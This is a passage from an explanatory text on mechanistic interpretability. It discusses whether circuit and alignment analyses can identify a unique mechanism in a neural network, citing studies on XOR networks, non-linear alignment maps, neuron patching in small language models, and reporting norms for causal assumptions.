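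Predictions may also fail to carry over from one model to another. Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, and compared the ones each model got wrong under the same kind of prompt. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both models got only 10% to 36% wrong. An established cause of one model's error is therefore weak evidence about another model, even if both give the same wrong answer.

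## Whether interventions can single out one mechanism

Each intervention described so far can rule out some explanations. Changing the order of the names, for example, distinguishes a head that copies the unrepeated name from one that copies whichever name comes first. Enough interventions might leave only one explanation of what a component does.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, fit only one set of values for its unknowns. Suppose we can measure only the sum of two numbers, and it is 5. The numbers could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, and measuring the sum again won't tell us which. We would need to measure something else, such as their difference, or assume something, such as that they are equal.

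In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. They require an explanation to state both what algorithm the network uses and where the network carries it out, so uniqueness can fail in three ways.

| What is not unique | What a researcher might find |
|---|---|
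| The circuit | Two sets of attention heads each reproduce the behaviour |
| The algorithm | One set of heads fits two different accounts of its steps |
| The alignment | One algorithm fits, but the signal that "John" is repeated could be in either of two places |

An alignment assigns each step of an algorithm to a place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm can match a network under every corresponding intervention, yet the match may not determine where the network represents each value.

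### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

When every possible circuit in a tiny network was tested by deleting the rest of the network, 85 circuits still gave the right answer on all the test data. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), in an average of 536 consistent ways. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

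An invented pair of neurons shows how one circuit can have several readings. The inputs are a and b.

| a, b | First neuron (2a + b) | Second neuron (a + 2b) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count the first neuron as on when its activation is above 0.5 and the second as on when its activation is above 2.5, the first computes OR and the second computes AND. XOR is then 1 when the first is on and the second is off. If we swap the two cut-offs, the neurons swap roles. If we set both cut-offs at 1.5, the first neuron copies a, the second copies b, and later layers compute all of XOR. All three interpretations fit every normal input.

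However, this search did not require a reading to stay correct when the neurons' values were changed. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 but give the first neuron its value from 1, 1, which is 3. If the first neuron is the OR gate, the answer should be 1, because the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off. If the neurons have the opposite roles, the answer should be 0, because the OR gate is off. The network can't give both answers, so this swap rules out at least one reading. The figure of 45,000 therefore mostly shows how little we can learn from a circuit's normal activity.

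Méloux and colleagues' other search did use interventions. They started from an algorithm and looked for neurons whose values, when swapped between inputs, gave exactly the results the algorithm predicts. They tried only two of the many possible algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments between algorithm and neurons with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. Perfect scores therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

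They repeated both searches on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

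The counts measure how many explanations pass, but not how much they differ. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these near-copies, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also question why a researcher should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

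It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. Networks that learned more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that some of the alternatives come from spare capacity. A language model has far more tasks to learn, but also far more components. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, though those layers had only three neurons each. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

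### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's intermediate values in a rotated version of the activation space. But a network might store a value in a more complicated way, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to values to be a rotation, or even linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. If researchers can use any reversible map, they can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak conditions. Two of these conditions explain why:

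- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A map can therefore work like a lookup table, recovering the input from the activations and assigning whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some activations that would produce it. The map can therefore turn each swapped combination of values into activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

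The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be trained, using the indirect-object task and Pythia models. Their algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order Mary, John, John or Mary, John, Mary. It outputs Mary in the first case and John in the second. With a flexible map, swapping this value produced the predicted name 100% of the time in untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the computation that appeared to be in the models.

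The flexible maps passed tests on new sentences, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the scores were low. They conclude that researchers should check whether an alignment generalises. This is useful because an alignment that captures a real signal for the order of the names should not depend on which names appear.

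Philosophers had met a similar problem in defining when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early theories required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's states. Critics argued that this made claims about computation trivial, and later theories added stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues accept causal abstraction as an account of what it means to carry out a computation, but they treat which maps to permit as a further question, which they tie to generalisation and prediction.

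In one of their examples, the task is to say whether two pairs of symbols have the same status, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One system checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Another checks the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four symbols, and copies that answer to the output. The status of the first pair and the final answer together determine the status of the second pair, so a reversible map can turn the second system's values into the first's, though a linear map cannot. A researcher who allows the reversible map will find a separate check of the second pair in the second system, which never makes one.

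One could therefore restrict the maps, and Sutter and colleagues advise using linear ones when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps' scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

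Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map is not enough. They imagine adding a neuron to an English model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes. The model also has a direction that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping in the value from "The woman next to the counter" changes the next word after "The man next to the counter" from "is" to "are". The experiment would then suggest that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

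This resembles the subspace illusion, but the model normally uses the direction that changes the verb, and the two directions represent different things. The researchers used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations to find such false features in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Requiring an alignment to be linear therefore rules out many false ones, but a linear alignment still needs other evidence.

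### Twelve neurons and a riddle about Simba

The network in Méloux and colleagues' main example has only six hidden neurons, so the same ambiguity may not affect claims about language models. Yavuz looked for it in the kind of neuron group that researchers report for real models. The inspiration was Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration, in which removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". According to Yavuz, Goodfire's public account does not explain how the company chose the number 18, how it removed the neurons or what effect removing smaller groups would have had.

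Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model in memory, so the study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a new selection of neurons. It therefore doesn't test Goodfire's group of neurons. Each of the 20 questions combined two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each model, Yavuz kept only the questions it answered correctly with a clear lead over the intermediate answer, which left 10 or 11.

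Yavuz then asked the model only for the intermediate answer ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), saved the activations of 12 selected neurons, and copied them into the run on the full question. In the table of results, a flip means the model scored the intermediate answer above the right one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
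| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest group that flipped the *Lion King* question | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Range of smallest groups across flipped questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two groups with no neuron in common each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz again tested all 4,096 subsets on every question to find the smaller groups. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in many cases two groups with no neurons in common could each change it. Yavuz identified these separate groups from the scores of the two answers, without checking what the model would go on to write.

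Two separate groups of neurons that each flip the answer may belong to one mechanism. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the scores by half a point towards "Simba", and the shifts add up. If "Scar" leads by 2 points, any five neurons are enough to flip the answer, so we can choose two groups of five with none in common. If "Scar" leads by 4 points, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the initial lead differs.

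The shifts in Yavuz's experiments were roughly additive, and whether separate groups existed seemed to depend on confidence. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer had led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the Qwen results and calls the finding exploratory. With so few questions, it could also reflect other differences between the questions.

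Part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from conveying "Simba". When Yavuz instead copied the 12 activations from a different two-part question, the right answer typically lost 85% to 92% of its lead. Unlike the neurons in Yavuz's study of capital cities, these neurons did vary in ways that mattered, but the experiment doesn't establish that they represent only the intermediate answer.

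### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Separate circuits may reflect one mechanism, just as separate groups of neurons may. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token was in the training data, and added a control that drew tokens according to their frequency. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

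The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in one band also helped in the others, and activations from one band could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Someone who compared only the circuits' connections might still conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference phantom specialisation.

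Repeating the search in the same band also produced different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. If two connections can do the same job, the algorithm can remove either but not both, and a small change in the inputs can determine which it keeps.

Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. Ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected this difference. On the original task, the tests could still have missed very small differences in accuracy, or differences at particular token positions or within a single component.

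A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on how it was tested. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this made circuits up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits can therefore look equally good because of connections that are not part of either one.

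These results conflict less with the others than the paper's title might suggest, because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | Test | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | All the explanations of a small network | Matching outputs, or matching predictions after swaps | The usual tests accept many explanations |
| Yavuz | Subsets of 12 neurons | Whether copying their activations flips the answer | Different neurons can be enough to change an answer |
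| Makou and colleagues | Circuits found with different tokens | Whether circuits and activations work across conditions | Different circuits can carry out the same computation |

Makou and colleagues agree that a search can return many valid circuits, but they present evidence against treating each one as a separate mechanism. The number of circuits in a network therefore probably overstates the number of mechanisms. That evidence does not account for Méloux and colleagues' finding that two algorithms with different steps both achieved perfect scores.

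Researchers can also test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, they conclude that the two models use the same algorithm.

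They checked this with transformers they built to detect, in six different ways, whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, transformers that sorted the list in different ways had an average similarity of 0.43, but the similarity between sorting and counting methods was only 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models had an average similarity of at least 0.73 within each family but 0.13 between families, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

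The method avoids choosing among possible descriptions of an algorithm. But on the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits from earlier studies to decide which components they could safely alter. If those circuits omit something important, some variants may not use the original algorithm.

### Stating what the evidence assumes

Lin and Liu summarise the general problem as "Validation is not identification". A successful test shows what changed when a researcher intervened. To attribute the change to a particular mechanism, the researcher also has to rule out other explanations, either with evidence or by assumption. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching, and earlier work on the indirect-object task shows why each can fail.

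| Assumption | Reason for doubt on the indirect-object task |
|---|---|
| The circuit includes every pathway that affects the behaviour | After Wang and colleagues removed certain sets of heads, the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09 points |
| Patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway | Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed the answer in an MLP layer that normally contributes almost nothing |
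| The score measures the behaviour of interest | The logit difference ignores every word except the two names |

Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to say so in the abstract and name the reasoning behind them. They also want the main text to list the assumptions in a separate section, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They borrow this norm from economics, where researchers routinely argue over whether stated assumptions justify a causal claim.

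Lin and Liu audited published papers to show that the field lacks this norm. In a hand-picked sample of ten, one coder found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. Two coders also found no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only modestly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that treated a successful test as proof of a causal claim was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

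Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. Low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information. A paper can also test an assumption without listing it, as Wang and colleagues did when they checked their circuit for completeness and reported where it failed.

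The proposal doesn't depend on the audit's numbers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might satisfy the proposal with standard paragraphs that nobody reads, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests. Stating assumptions lets readers see which alternatives an experiment ruled out and which its authors excluded by assumption, though it doesn't make an explanation unique.

### When prediction and control are enough

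Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique. On this view, we can judge an explanation by whether it predicts what a model will do or helps us change it, and several explanations may do this equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but give identical predictions. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues as a pragmatic claim that a learned direction can be useful for prediction and control even if it works through an unusual pathway. Barez and colleagues list six approaches to the field, including pragmatic interpretability and an ambitious approach that aims for complete understanding.

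The pragmatic view is convincing when the remaining explanations predict the same results for everything we plan to do. In the invented XOR network, all three readings of the neurons predict the same answer for every normal input, so any of them is good enough for predicting the network's answers. But they predict different results if the first neuron's value is changed, so anyone who plans to change it needs to know more.

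Preventing an answer can also require more knowledge of a model than producing it. A researcher needs only one group of neurons that works to make a model answer "Simba", but to ensure that it never gives that answer, she has to block every route to it, including routes that become active only after she has blocked the others.
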